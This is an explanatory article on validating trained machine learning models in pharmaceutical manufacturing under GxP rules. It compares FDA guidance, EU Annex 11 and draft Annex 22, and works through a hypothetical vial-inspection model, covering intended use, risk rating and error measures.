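# Validating machine learning components in pharmaceutical computerized systems

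## What validation means for drug makers, and what a trained model changes

Computerized system validation means producing documented evidence that a computerized system does what its intended use requires and continues to do so. Drug makers do it because medicines regulators hold them to "good practice" (GxP) rules. The x stands for the area, which can be manufacturing (GMP), laboratories, clinical trials, distribution, or monitoring a medicine's safety once patients are taking it.

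The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the EU's manufacturing rules that deals with computers, defines a computerized system as software and hardware that together perform certain functions. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates align their work, uses a wider definition in its guide for inspectors, *Good Practices for Computerised Systems in Regulated “GXP” Environments* (2007). Its definition also includes the equipment or process under control and the procedures that people follow in running it. PIC/S calls the company that operates such a system the regulated user. That company answers to inspectors for the system even if a supplier wrote all the code.

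### Why testing the medicine is not enough

A patient cannot tell by looking whether a tablet contains the right dose, and a factory cannot test every tablet, because testing usually destroys the tablet. *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page for the public, gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If 2,000 tablets in that batch (one in a thousand) were faulty, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time.

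Sterility tests on injectable medicines have the same weakness. FDA's 2004 guidance on the subject, quoted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?*, gives the example of a lot of 10,000 units, ten of them contaminated. A test on 20 units would pass that lot 98% of the time. The laboratory would need to test and destroy about 2,600 units to have a 95% chance of catching at least one contaminated unit.

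Regulators therefore focus mostly on how a medicine is made. US law calls a drug "adulterated" if the company did not follow the manufacturing rules when making it. FDA notes that such a drug may have nothing wrong with it, but the company lacks the evidence to show that it is sound.

The same burden applies to software that runs the process or keeps its records. A wrong temperature in a sterilizer's program can spoil a whole batch, and a database that loses a failed test result can lead to the release of a bad one. Under Annex 11, the company should validate the application, and replacing manual work with a computerized system must not reduce product quality or process control. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which the agency wrote for medical devices and has since replaced in part, applies the same reasoning about tests to software. Most programs are too complex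 to test exhaustively, so developers have to combine tests with written requirements, reviews and a controlled way of working.

### A line of vials

Visual inspection does not damage a vial, so it doesn't have to be limited to a sample. Manufacturers must inspect every container of a sterile product after filling and closing it, as Mahler, Folzer and colleagues explain in *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* (2025). They class a crack in the sidewall as critical, because the vial may no longer be sterile, and a loose particle of non-biological origin in the liquid as major. Trained inspectors miss some defects, and their chance of catching one depends on the light, the container, the time they have and their skill.

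In this hypothetical example, a company fills 10 mL glass vials with a clear injectable liquid, 20,000 to a batch. About 200 vials in a typical batch are defective, and perhaps ten of those are cracked. People have sorted the vials by eye until now, but the company wants a machine to do it. In the machine, a gripper spins each vial, a camera photographs it, software returns "accept" or "reject", and a gate diverts the rejects. One program measures the height of the liquid and compares it with a limit that an engineer entered. Another, a trained model, detects cracks and particles.

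### From requirements to release, and afterwards

Validation of the fill-height check follows the classic sequence. It begins with user requirements, which state what the system must and must not do. PIC/S wants these to be definitive and testable, so the requirement should be "rejects every vial containing less than 9.8 mL" rather than "detects underfilled vials". A functional specification then describes how the system will meet the requirement (measure the liquid, signal the gate), and a design specification defines the parts, from the lamp to the program's modules. The supplier then builds the system.

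Testing works back up through the same documents:

- Installation qualification (IQ) compares the installed system with the design specification: the right camera, the right lamp, the right software version.
- Operational qualification (OQ) compares its functions with the functional specification. A tester might send through vials filled to 9.7, 9.8 and 9.9 mL and record what the gate does.
- Performance qualification (PQ) compares the system with the user requirements in its real surroundings, with product on the line at production speed.

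The V-model is named for its diagram, in which the specifications run down the left side of a V, the build sits at the bottom, and the tests climb the right side, each opposite the specification it checks. A traceability matrix is a table that links requirements to their specifications and tests.

The regulated user then formally accepts the system and releases it into live use. The system is now in a validated state, meaning the evidence applies to the version in operation, and much of the later work keeps it in that state. Under the European Commission's Annex 11, the regulated user may change the system only through a defined procedure, known as change control, and must periodically review the system's incidents, upgrades, deviations and performance.

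FDA supports its insistence on change control with recall data. The agency attributed 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software, and 192 of those 242 to defects introduced by changes made after the software's first release. The data are old and come from devices, but in any software a small change in one place can cause a fault in a distant part of the program. FDA therefore asks developers to re-establish the validation after any change, and to retest vulnerable parts of the program that they did not intend to change.

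### GAMP 5 and its categories

Annex 11 is a few pages long, so companies turn to GAMP (Good Automated Manufacturing Practice) for the detail. A UK industry forum first wrote GAMP as a guide for software suppliers, and ISPE, an international pharmaceutical engineering society, now publishes it. The fifth version, GAMP 5, came out in 2008 and its second edition in 2022. ISPE's *GAMP® 5 Guide* divides a system's life into concept, project, operation and retirement, and sorts software into categories by how much of it is specific to one customer. TechnoLynx's *GAMP 5 Guidelines*, a vendor's summary, labels Category 1 infrastructure software. Category 2 covered firmware, the software fixed inside a device, until GAMP 5 dropped the category. The approaches below follow the summary from the earlier GAMP 4 that PIC/S reprinted.

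| Category | Software | Illustration from the vial line | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure | Operating system of the inspection computer | Record the version; tests of the application exercise it indirectly |
| 3 | Standard package | Label printing program | Record the version; check it against user requirements |
| 4 | Configurable package | Batch record system, set up for this company's products | Record the configuration too; normally audit the supplier if the use is critical and complex |
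| 5 | Custom | Program connecting this camera to this gate | Audit the supplier; validate the complete system |

The second edition made the scheme more flexible. *What You Need to Know About GAMP® 5 Guide, 2nd Edition* (Wyn and Clark, 2023) describes categories 3 to 5 as a continuum and says the category is only one factor in deciding how much work a system needs. It also stresses that the life cycle need not be linear, so a team can specify and test in repeated short rounds.

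A trained model fits the table badly. The library that runs it may be a standard package with thousands of users, but the parameters that determine its outputs exist at only one company and were not written by a programmer. The second edition has an appendix on artificial intelligence, but according to ISPE's *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, members still sent its specialists a large number of questions about "how, if at all, AI could be validated". ISPE wrote a separate guide in response.

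### Where a trained model gets its behaviour

Automated inspection can use fixed rules instead of machine learning. *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* (Jambon, Forat and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a device that compared 40 successive images of a spun vial and flagged moving objects above a set size, which was 100 micrometres, or 1 millimetre where the vial contained fibres. The device missed the fibres in 86 of 120 inspections. Three technicians made no mistakes on the same set of 16 vials. This very small trial of one machine is weak evidence about automated inspection in general, but it illustrates how hard it is to write a good rule for telling a pale fibre from everything else that moves in a vial.

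Machine learning replaces the written rule with a formula that contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. The formula, f(x; θ), uses the parameters θ to turn x, the brightness of every pixel in the photograph, into a score between 0 and 1. The line rejects the vial if the score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.

Nobody picks θ by hand. Developers gather photographs of vials that experts have already judged, the training set, and an algorithm adjusts θ until the scores agree with the judgements. It needs a measure of error, the loss. For a vial that the experts called defective, a common choice is −ln f(x; θ), which is about 0.1 if the score is 0.9 and 2.3 if the score is 0.1. At each step the algorithm works out how the average loss L would respond to a small change in each parameter, then shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

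θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L is the list of those responses and η is the size of the step. After many thousands of steps, the scores separate good vials from bad ones without anyone having described what a crack looks like.

The judgements come from people, which limits what the model can learn. In *Automated tomographic assessment of structural defects of freeze-dried pharmaceuticals*, Müller, Sack and colleagues (2024) had two independent experts grade 720 vials and treated the grades as the truth. *The Automated Inspection of Opaque Liquid Vaccines* (2020) reported that its networks almost matched human performance, but human judgements were the reference, so the humans scored 100% by definition. Such a comparison cannot reveal a defect that the people missed. Experts also follow their company's rules, which differ. In a survey of 13 manufacturers that Mahler and colleagues cite,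 38% classed every visible particle as critical, 38% classed every one as major, and the rest classed some as critical and others as major.

Suppose the vial company trains its model on 8,000 labelled vials and sets aside another 2,000 as a validation set (these figures are also illustrative). During development, the developers use the validation set to decide when to stop training or which of twenty candidate versions to keep. The version that scores best was probably a little lucky on those 2,000 vials, so its score overstates how well it would do on new vials. To get an unbiased estimate, the developers need a test set, which is data that played no part in any of these choices.

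The term "validation set" causes confusion because it has almost nothing to do with validation as drug makers use the word. When a data scientist reports having validated a model, they may mean only that it did well on the vials used to tune it, but a quality manager will understand that the requirements, qualification tests and approvals are complete. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a proposed set of rules for AI in medicines manufacturing, lists the term in its glossary as "Validation dataset (in AI)". EMA, the EU's medicines agency, was still drafting the annex in mid-2026.

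### Three assumptions that no longer hold

Classic validation assumes that people wrote down the system's behaviour. A reviewer can read the line in the fill-height program that sets the limit at 9.8 mL. Three test vials are good evidence because the code treats every volume below the limit the same way, so a correct result at 9.7 mL also holds for 9.5 mL. Nobody writes down the behaviour of a trained model. The design specification can record its structure and training procedure, but a reviewer learns nothing from reading the parameters θ. A correct verdict on one cracked vial is evidence about the next only to the extent that the two cracks are alike in ways nobody can list. The company therefore has to count errors on a sample, like the laboratory with its 100 tablets.

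Drug makers have long bought programs whose code they could not see. PIC/S mentions a British government term for these, "software of uncertain pedigree", and advises more scrutiny of the supplier's working methods. Somebody at the supplier could still read that code, but even the supplier of a trained model cannot tell how it will behave by reading its parameters. Drug makers therefore have to scrutinize the data as well, but Annex 11 has no clause on training data or on keeping test data independent. Adam Cross, who works for a software vendor, makes this point in European Pharmaceutical Review.

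Validation also assumes that the same input gives the same output, so that a test passed today is evidence about tomorrow's run and about an identical copy on another line. A large language model, which generates text, usually draws each next word at random from a weighted list. It can therefore answer correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, and measuring how often it is right takes repeated runs. The vial model, with θ fixed, should return the same score every time for the same photograph. Its output is deterministic, even though a score such as 0.93 may look like a probability. In the draft Annex 22, PIC/S would allow only models with deterministic output in critical applications, which are those with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

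Fixed rules can still give inconsistent verdicts on the same vial, because two photographs of it are different inputs. Jambon and colleagues ran one 50 mL vial containing fibres through their rule-based device 30 times, and the device gave the wrong verdict in 43% of the runs.

The last assumption is that software behaves the same way until someone changes its code. FDA observed in 2002 that software does not wear out. But retraining can change how a model behaves while the code stays the same. If the vial company adds 500 photographs of a new kind of defect and trains the model again, every parameter may change, and the new version may miss cracks that the old one caught. Comparing the code of the two versions would not show this, so change control has to cover the parameters and the training data too.

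Some models keep learning during use, without anyone approving each change. PIC/S would bar these from critical applications and allow only static models, whose parameters stay fixed. A static model's test results can still become outdated through drift, which is a change in the inputs or in their relation to the right answer. For example, if the company switches to a glass supplier whose vials have a slightly greener tint, the code and parameters stay the same, but the test results come from vials that the line no longer fills.

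## Deciding which rules apply and how much assurance a use needs

Suppose the vial company sells its medicine in the United States and the European Union. In the US, its computers must comply with 21 CFR 211.68, the section of the drug manufacturing rules on automatic and electronic equipment, and with 21 CFR Part 11, on electronic records and signatures. In the EU, they must comply with Annex 11 and, once it takes effect, Annex 22. The company is also likely to consult nonbinding guidance, including GAMP 5, a newer GAMP guide on AI, and two FDA documents, one on the software that medical device makers use in production and the other on the credibility of AI models.

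| Text | Who must follow it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 211.68 | Makers of drugs for the US market | In force |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Companies that keep, in electronic form, records that FDA rules require | In force |
| FDA guidance on software assurance | Nobody; advice to makers of medical devices | Final, 3 February 2026 |
| FDA guidance on AI credibility | Nobody; advice to companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug | Issued as a draft in January 2025 |
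| Annex 11 (2011) | Makers of medicines for the EU market | In force, with a revision in draft |
| Annex 22 | Nobody yet | Draft of July 2025; EMA expects publication in early 2027 |
| GAMP 5, second edition, and the GAMP guide on AI | Nobody; industry advice | Published in 2022 and July 2025 |

Annexes 11 and 22 belong to the EU's manufacturing rules, so a company that uses a model in a clinical trial or to sort reports of side effects needs other guidance. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of the group that steers data and AI work across the EU's medicines agencies, list the texts being prepared for those areas. The agencies expected a mature draft of an annex on computerized systems in clinical trials by late 2026, and they plan to consult in 2027 on questions and answers about AI in safety monitoring.

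### What US law requires of a drug maker

Under 21 CFR 211.68, a drug maker may use computers in production if they perform their function satisfactorily. The company must check them under a written program, keep records of the checks, and let only authorized people change production records. It must also verify the computer's inputs and outputs, to a degree that depends on the system's complexity and reliability. The rule is no more specific than that, so a company could not use it to decide whether to test a model on 500 vials or 50,000.

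Part 11 applies to electronic records that another FDA regulation requires a company to keep. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) gives one example of records that Part 11 generally covers and one of records it does not. If a company keeps electronic evidence that a program correctly checks materials before production, Part 11 generally applies, because the company needs that evidence to show that the program is in a validated state. Part 11 does not apply to the routine activity logs that a purchased program saves automatically at startup, if nobody needs them as evidence. By the same reasoning, the vial company's electronic records of its model's acceptance test would fall under Part 11.

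The software assurance guidance also contains a full method for deciding how much assurance software needs, but FDA wrote it for companies that make medical devices, not medicines. Even device makers may use another approach. FDA first issued the final version in September 2025 and replaced it in February 2026, a day after a rewritten quality regulation for device makers took effect.

Drug makers have practical reasons to use the guidance anyway. It answers the question that 21 CFR 211.68 leaves open, and FDA's device and biologics centres consulted the agency's drug centre when they wrote it. It also refers readers to GAMP 5, which most drug makers already follow. Companies that sell products combining a drug with a device, such as prefilled syringes, have a more direct reason. For the vial company, though, the guidance is only a way of reasoning. If an inspector asks how the company complies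 with 21 CFR 211.68, it has to show that its checks satisfy that rule.

FDA has a separate document on AI for the drug industry, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. IFPMA (2026), the international federation of drug makers' associations, includes it in a list of FDA guidance relevant to AI in manufacturing. The January 2025 draft is about models whose output supports a regulatory decision on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and it has seven steps:

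1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's context of use, meaning its role and the limits of that role.
3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible enough for that risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

The risk in step 3 depends on the model's influence, which is how much its output counts in the decision compared with other evidence, and on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's examples, a company wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The company also measures the volume in a sample of vials before release, so the model has less influence than it would if it decided alone. Anyone relying on the draft should check whether FDA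 has since issued a final version.

### The EU's annexes, in force and in draft

The 2011 version of Annex 11 is still in force. The European Commission published a much longer revision for consultation on 10 July 2025, together with the first draft of Annex 22 and a revised chapter on documentation. The consultation closed on 7 October, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). That working group of inspectors from across the EU wrote the drafts in cooperation with PIC/S. It began by revising Annex 11 and decided during that work to cover AI in a separate annex.

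The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* outlines changes to Annex 11 that would require companies to apply risk management at every stage of a system's life, keep its requirements up to date, and oversee their suppliers more closely. The draft also strengthens controls on audit trails, electronic signatures and security. In a talk summarized by McGhee (2026) in *Innovation and Regulation*, Ib Alstrup, an inspector at the Danish Medicines Agency whose team is working on both annexes, said Annex 11 would grow from four and a half pages to 19.

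Alstrup also described an inspection which found that nobody had validated a critical system used in clinical trials. A large drug company had accepted a cloud vendor's assurances about the system. The vendor then refused to deal with the auditors, and approval of the product came four months late. To address this problem, draft Annex 22 would require the regulated user to hold and review the documentation on a model's training and testing, even if a supplier had done all of the work.

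Alstrup said in December 2025 that the draft of Annex 22 had drawn 5,600 comments, though McGhee's summary is the only source for this figure and the Danish agency did not vet the article. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that the drafters had finished reviewing the comments on Annex 22 and had sorted around 2,900 on Annex 11, which they still had to review in detail. Many commenters objected to the exclusion of generative models from critical uses, and EMA held an expert workshop on the subject on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The software vendor Scilife pointed out later in July that the workshop did not amend the draft.

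EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of sending the final texts of both annexes to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The June minutes put the publication of Annex 22 in early 2027. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, on the trade site Pharmaceutical Online, still described it as a draft in November 2026.

Companies will probably have some time between the annex's publication and the date it takes effect. A small revision of Annex 19, on reference samples, took effect three months after the Commission published it in June 2026. The 2022 revision of Annex 1, a much bigger text on sterile products, took effect in August 2023.

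Inspectorates outside the EU may also adopt Annex 22. PIC/S, which has 57 participating authorities, keeps its manufacturing guide equivalent to the EU's and invites its non-European members to carry changes over into their own guides. The September 2026 revision of the PIC/S guide changed only Annex 19. PIC/S also scheduled a seminar for regulators on digital technology in manufacturing for early November. Its news up to 12 November doesn't mention an expert circle on AI.

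The vial company could wait for the final text, but a validation project takes months and the line may still be running years later. Planning from the draft carries little risk for the company because the main dispute is about generative and adaptive models, and the vial model is neither. The final text will probably add material on training data, however. The draft has detailed sections on test data but none on training data, and many commenters wanted one that also dealt with bias. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, told O'Connell in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters were still considering how to respond.

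### GAMP's advice on AI

Appendix D11 in the second edition of GAMP 5 covers AI and places model development within the usual GAMP life cycle. The team prepares data, trains the model and evaluates it in repeated rounds during the project phase, then monitors it in operation. In July 2025, ISPE published a separate 290-page guide, which it presents as an extension of GAMP 5, so a company would still start from the intended use of the whole system and let risk determine the effort. ISPE sells the guide, and the free information about it is largely ISPE's own articles, which are a reasonable source for its purpose but a poor one for judging its quality.

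Regulators do not enforce GAMP, so a company may use its own method, but it will have to explain that method to inspectors who know GAMP well.

### FDA's method, step by step

Under FDA's software assurance guidance, a company first identifies the software's intended use: directly in production or quality management, in support of them, or neither. Software that automates inspection is used directly. A tool for testing production software plays a supporting role and also needs validation, though usually less. Email and accounting programs fall into neither group and generally need no validation.

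FDA recommends asking this about each function, since one program may do several jobs. In its example of an ordinary spreadsheet, assessing the vendor and installing the program properly may be enough if staff only enter times and temperatures from a curing process. If someone adds a formula that uses those readings to calculate whether the process is working well, the company may need to validate the formula. On the vial line, the company would likewise assess the model's classification of each vial separately from the screen that shows the day's reject count.

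The next step is to list the ways each function could foreseeably fail. A failure can be foreseeable without being likely, and FDA gives the example of a power cut. Other causes it mentions include bad configuration, weak security, faulty data transfer and operator error. Conventional software mostly works until something like this happens, but a trained model also makes mistakes under normal conditions. Even with the lamp, camera and settings in order, the vial model will sooner or later accept a cracked vial. A model's wrong verdicts are therefore always a foreseeable failure, and the company needs to know how often they happen. FDA's guidance has no procedure for setting an acceptable error rate.

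The company then decides whether the function poses a "high process risk", meaning that a failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. FDA writes about harm from a device, but a drug maker can apply the same test to harm from the medicine. FDA's examples include software that controls a temperature essential to safety, and software that inspects product or determines whether it is acceptable with little or no human review. Software that only records data for monitoring, routes corrective actions or sends alerts about exceptions is generally not high process risk. FDA accepts that risk is a spectrum, and a company may call a risk "moderate" or "low", but the guidance treats all risks below high the same way.

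FDA illustrates the difference between intermediate and high risk with two hypothetical factories that use software to order materials. In the first, the software has the materials delivered to the production line, where a qualified person checks them before use. That person should reject any wrong material, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In the second, the software also checks the materials, and no qualified person checks them before use. The ordering function is no more likely to fail, but a mistake can now reach the product, so the manufacturer rates the risk as high.

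The person in this example is a strong control because they check all the materials and examine them directly rather than relying on the software's output. Many human checks are weaker. For example, staff on the vial line might re-inspect 200 of the roughly 19,800 vials that the model accepts from each batch (an illustrative figure). If the model has accepted one cracked vial, there is about a 1% chance that it is among the 200. This check might reveal that the model had started to fail badly, but it would almost never stop a single cracked vial from reaching a patient, so the company could not use it to lower the risk rating.

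Once the company has rated the risk, it chooses its assurance activities. The effort should match the harm a patient could suffer if the process risk is high, and the effect on the process if it is lower. FDA suggests scripted tests, or a mix of scripted and unscripted tests, for high-risk functions and mostly unscripted ones for the rest, but it allows exceptions in both cases.

A company can also count work that it or others already do toward assurance, such as the supplier's own validation, later inspection of the product, or continuous monitoring of the software. When auditing a supplier is not feasible, FDA lets companies rely on certifications and a review of the supplier's documents instead. Such evidence is weaker for a trained model. A supplier may have tested its crack detector thoroughly on another company's vials, but the results may not hold with different glass, liquid and lighting.

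The last step is to record the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, the tests and any problems they revealed, whether the software is acceptable, and who did the testing and when. FDA's sample record, for a spreadsheet that graphs data on faulty product, takes up less than a page. In the example, the tester typed text into a field meant for numbers and got an immediate error. The company restricted the field to numbers, repeated the test and accepted the spreadsheet. FDA advises against collecting more evidence than the risk calls for, and prefers logs that the software already keeps to paper copies and screenshots.

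FDA lists AI and machine learning tools among the software for which companies can use this method. However, the four worked examples in the guidance's appendix are all conventional systems with no trained model: a system for handling nonconforming product, a system for managing staff training, a data analysis package, and an online project management service. A drug maker can take the risk rating from the guidance, but draft Annex 22 has more on the evidence a model needs.

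### The test in draft Annex 22

PIC/S and the EU inspectors wrote the draft for critical applications in the manufacture of medicines and active substances, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft requires these applications to use static models with deterministic output, which excludes all generative AI, including large language models.

A company may use generative AI in non-critical applications if qualified and trained staff are responsible for ensuring that its outputs are suitable. The company may also consider the annex's principles "where applicable", which is a weak obligation. Annex 11 still applies to the computerized system around any model used in manufacturing, whether or not the application is critical.

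A high rating under FDA's method means more work, whatever the technology, but a critical rating under the draft can rule a technology out. Companies therefore have a much stronger incentive to argue about the rating under the draft.

The two tests also differ on records. In FDA's appendix, an imaginary manufacturer assesses a function that records which employees have completed their training. It rates the function's risk below high because a failure would damage the integrity of a quality record but would not foreseeably compromise safety. In the draft annex, direct impact on data integrity is enough to make an application critical. If the vial company used a model to read handwritten batch records and enter the figures into a database, the model might be critical under the draft annex but below high risk under FDA's test.

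For FDA, a check by a qualified person can bring a function below the high-risk threshold. The effect of a human check is less clear in the draft annex, because nobody has defined "direct" impact. If an inspector looks at every vial and the model only advises, one could argue that the model's impact is indirect and that the annex does not apply. But the draft includes clauses on models that give input to a human decision, so it is evidently meant to cover at least some of them. Under those clauses, a company that relies on the human check in place of some testing must describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's performance and keep records. Depending on the risk, it may also have to review every output.

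The drafters may change the test. According to McGhee, Alstrup said that reviewers at health authorities had confused "critical" with the existing term "GMP critical", and that the group was considering wording based on high impact and low detectability instead. Cuddy told O'Connell that the group would also decide whether to stop relying on the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models and look at a model's effect on product quality and patient safety. A test based on detectability would be closer to FDA's. In FDA's example, the person who checks the stock matters because they would detect the error.

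### Four uses at the vial company

The table applies both texts to four hypothetical uses. The classifications are interpretations, and each depends on the assumption beside it.

| Use | Assumption | FDA's method | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vial rejection | The model is static, and nobody re-inspects every accepted vial | High process risk | Critical; the company may use the model and must follow the annex |
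| Deviation classification | The model's grade determines whether anyone investigates before release | High process risk | Critical; the company may use only a static model with deterministic output |
| Drafting procedures with a language model | Qualified staff check and approve every text | Not high | Probably not critical; qualified staff are responsible for the text |
| Predictive maintenance | The model's warnings come on top of a fixed maintenance schedule | Not high | Probably not critical; Annex 11 still applies |

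Vial rejection is the easiest to classify, because FDA lists inspection with little human review as an example of high process risk, and the draft Annex 22 uses "accept" and "reject" as an example of a model's output. The program that measures fill height on the same line is also high risk under FDA's method, since an underfilled vial may give a patient too little medicine. But it falls outside Annex 22 because an engineer entered its limit and the program was not trained on data. The company would therefore validate the two programs under different EU texts, although they run on the same machine.

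A deviation is a departure from an approved procedure or an expected result, such as a door left open in a clean area. Staff report each deviation and grade it as minor, major or critical. Suppose a model does the grading, and the company doesn't investigate minor deviations before releasing a batch. If the model grades a possible loss of sterility as minor, the company may release the batch without an investigation. FDA's appendix describes a comparable function in a system for nonconforming product. The function prompts staff to decide whether product that has left the manufacturer's control needs correction or removal. The manufacturer in the example rates this function as high risk because a failure could prevent a necessary recall from starting.

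The rating would drop if the model only sent each report to the right department and a specialist there graded it independently. FDA does not class the routing of corrective actions as high-risk, and under the draft annex the company could then argue that the use was not critical. Deviation reports are free text, so a language model is an obvious tool for reading them. Under the current draft, the company could use one for routing if that argument held, but not for grading that determines release.

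An error in a written procedure can be as dangerous as a missed crack. If a language model drafts a sterilization procedure and writes 112 °C where the process needs 121 °C, operators could leave a batch unsterile. The use stays below high risk only because someone who knows the process, much like the qualified person who checks the stock, reads and approves the draft before anyone follows it. Under the draft annex, that person also takes responsibility for the text. If the company let the model change procedures on the factory floor without that approval, the use would be high risk under FDA's method and the draft annex would prohibit the model.

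Predictive maintenance uses readings such as vibration and motor current to estimate when a part will wear out. As long as the company keeps its fixed maintenance schedule, a missed warning leaves it no worse off than having no model. The company could use a model that keeps learning from new readings, because the draft excludes such models only from critical applications.

The answer changes if the company drops the schedule and services the machine only when the maintenance model gives a warning. Suppose the model misses wear in the gripper that spins each vial. The vials spin too slowly, particles stay at the bottom, and the camera photographs clear liquid. The inspection model then accepts vials it would have rejected before the gripper wore down. Under FDA's method this is a high process risk, unless another control, such as a speed sensor that stops the line, would catch the fault.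 Under the draft annex, the company could still argue that a maintenance model has no direct impact on any vial. That argument would be weaker under the wording that Alstrup described, because without the sensor the fault has a high impact and is hard to detect.

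## Writing the intended use and the acceptance criteria

The requirement for the fill-height program fits in one sentence because "less than 9.8 mL" covers every case. No such sentence can be written for cracks and particles, but the company can still describe the model's task without describing how the model does it. It has to state which vials the model will inspect, which verdict is right for each kind, and how often the model may be wrong. Section 3 of the draft Annex 22 covers the first two points as intended use, and section 4 covers the last.

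Pictures can partly replace written rules. Mahler and colleagues recommend keeping a library of defects for each product, with a photograph of every defect or a drawing if no example exists. The company also needs examples of what to ignore. Jorge Delgado of the drug maker Amgen, interviewed in Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025), said that conventional machines mistake glare for cracks and bubbles for particles. By some estimates, these machines reject up to 20% of good product, and sometimes more.

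### The input sample space

In the draft, PIC/S asks for a full description of the input sample space, which is the data the model should handle, including "all common and rare variations". The company must also identify the model's limitations and any inputs that could be erroneous or biased.

Rare variations are a problem because the model was trained on few examples of them. Hospital staff interviewed for *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set* said that the particles they found in injectable medicines were most often fibres, less often glass, and even less often rubber from stoppers. Photographs collected from ordinary production would probably be just as unbalanced.

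A model can also do well on typical inputs and badly on unusual ones. *Beyond Human Performance* (Mandal, Rachidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that counts bacterial colonies on Petri dishes at the drug maker GSK. It detected 99% of colonies, but its performance fell on contaminated plates, plates with plastic artifacts and unclear images. The team added a second model, a vision-language model, that first sorts plates into valid and invalid. The draft annex would bar this type of model from critical uses, but the vial company could get a similar benefit from a simple check on brightness and focus.

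No company can list variations it has never seen or imagined, so "all" is best read as all those found in its records or known to its staff. The company must approve the description before acceptance testing starts, and a process expert has to take responsibility for it. A data scientist can see what is in the photographs but may not know that the factory buys glass from two suppliers. In its comments on the draft, ISPE (2025) asked for a definition of who counts as an expert. It also worried that requiring "in-depth knowledge of the process" would rule out models for new processes, though the draft does not say that the process must be an old one.

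### A specimen for the vial model

The details below are illustrative.

| Part | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Task | Return "accept" or "reject" for each vial, based on cracks and on particles in the liquid. A separate program checks fill height. |
| Vials | Clear 10 mL vials from glass supplier A, filled with product P on line 1, stoppered and capped. |
| Photographs | Taken by the line's own camera after the spin, with the lamp within 5% of its set brightness. |
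| Reject | Any crack, any particle of 150 micrometres or more, and the smaller coloured or shiny particles shown in the defect library. |
| Ignore | Bubbles, droplets above the liquid, mould seams and glare. |
| Rare variations | Rubber fragments, fibres stuck to the glass, cracks in the base, several defects in one vial. |
| Limitations | The model cannot judge glass hidden by the cap. Nobody has tested it on other glass, products or vial sizes. |
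| Erroneous inputs | If a photograph is blurred, dark or incomplete, the line sends the vial to a person. |
| Possible bias | The training set contains few rubber fragments, and all its cracked vials came from one filling machine. |
| Subgroups | Cracks, glass particles, fibres, rubber fragments, good vials with bubbles, other good vials. |

The size limit comes from the industry guide *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025). The guide defines a visible particle as one of at least 150 micrometres, which people can find at least 70% of the time in a clear solution, but it also includes some smaller coloured or shiny particles. If people made the final decision, the text might also have to state their responsibility.

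A vague statement of intended use might read, "The model inspects filled vials and rejects defective ones." A team could satisfy it with a test on 500 vials that all have large cracks. If the company then switched to greener glass, staff couldn't tell from the statement that the model was working outside its tested range. And if the model missed an 80-micrometre speck of metal, they could argue about whether the vial had been defective.

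The draft suggests forming subgroups by the model's output, by site or equipment, by material or product, or by task features such as defect type and severity. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a case where site mattered. A client's model graded deviations, and each grade looked reasonable to the people who approved it. When the client compared sites, it found that the model had rated every deviation at one of them medium or low, although some deserved a high rating. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging.

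### Measuring the errors

Suppose a model inspects a million vials, of which 0.1% are defective. It rejects 99% of the defective vials and accepts 99% of the good ones. A confusion matrix is a table that compares the model's verdicts with the vials' true condition. Here "positive" means "reject", and the company should document that definition because a reader could think "positive" means the vial passed.

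| | Model rejects | Model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Defective vial | 990 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Good vial | 9,990 false positives (FP) | 989,010 true negatives (TN) |

The draft names several measures that a company can calculate from these four numbers:

- Sensitivity, the share of defective vials that the model rejects, is TP / (TP + FN) = 990 / 1,000 = 99%.
- Specificity, the share of good vials that it accepts, is TN / (TN + FP) = 989,010 / 999,000 = 99%.
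- Precision, the share of rejected vials that are defective, is TP / (TP + FP) = 990 / 10,980, or about 9%.
- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (TP + TN) / 1,000,000 = 99%.
- F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, is 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), or about 0.17.

About ten out of eleven rejected vials are good, even though the model classifies 99% of both good and defective vials correctly. Good vials outnumber defective ones by 999 to 1, so a 1% error rate on good vials produces about ten times as many false rejects as there are defective vials.

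Accuracy is nearly useless here because a program that accepted every vial would be 99.9% accurate and catch no cracks. F1 gives precision and sensitivity equal weight, even if a missed crack is much worse than a wasted vial.

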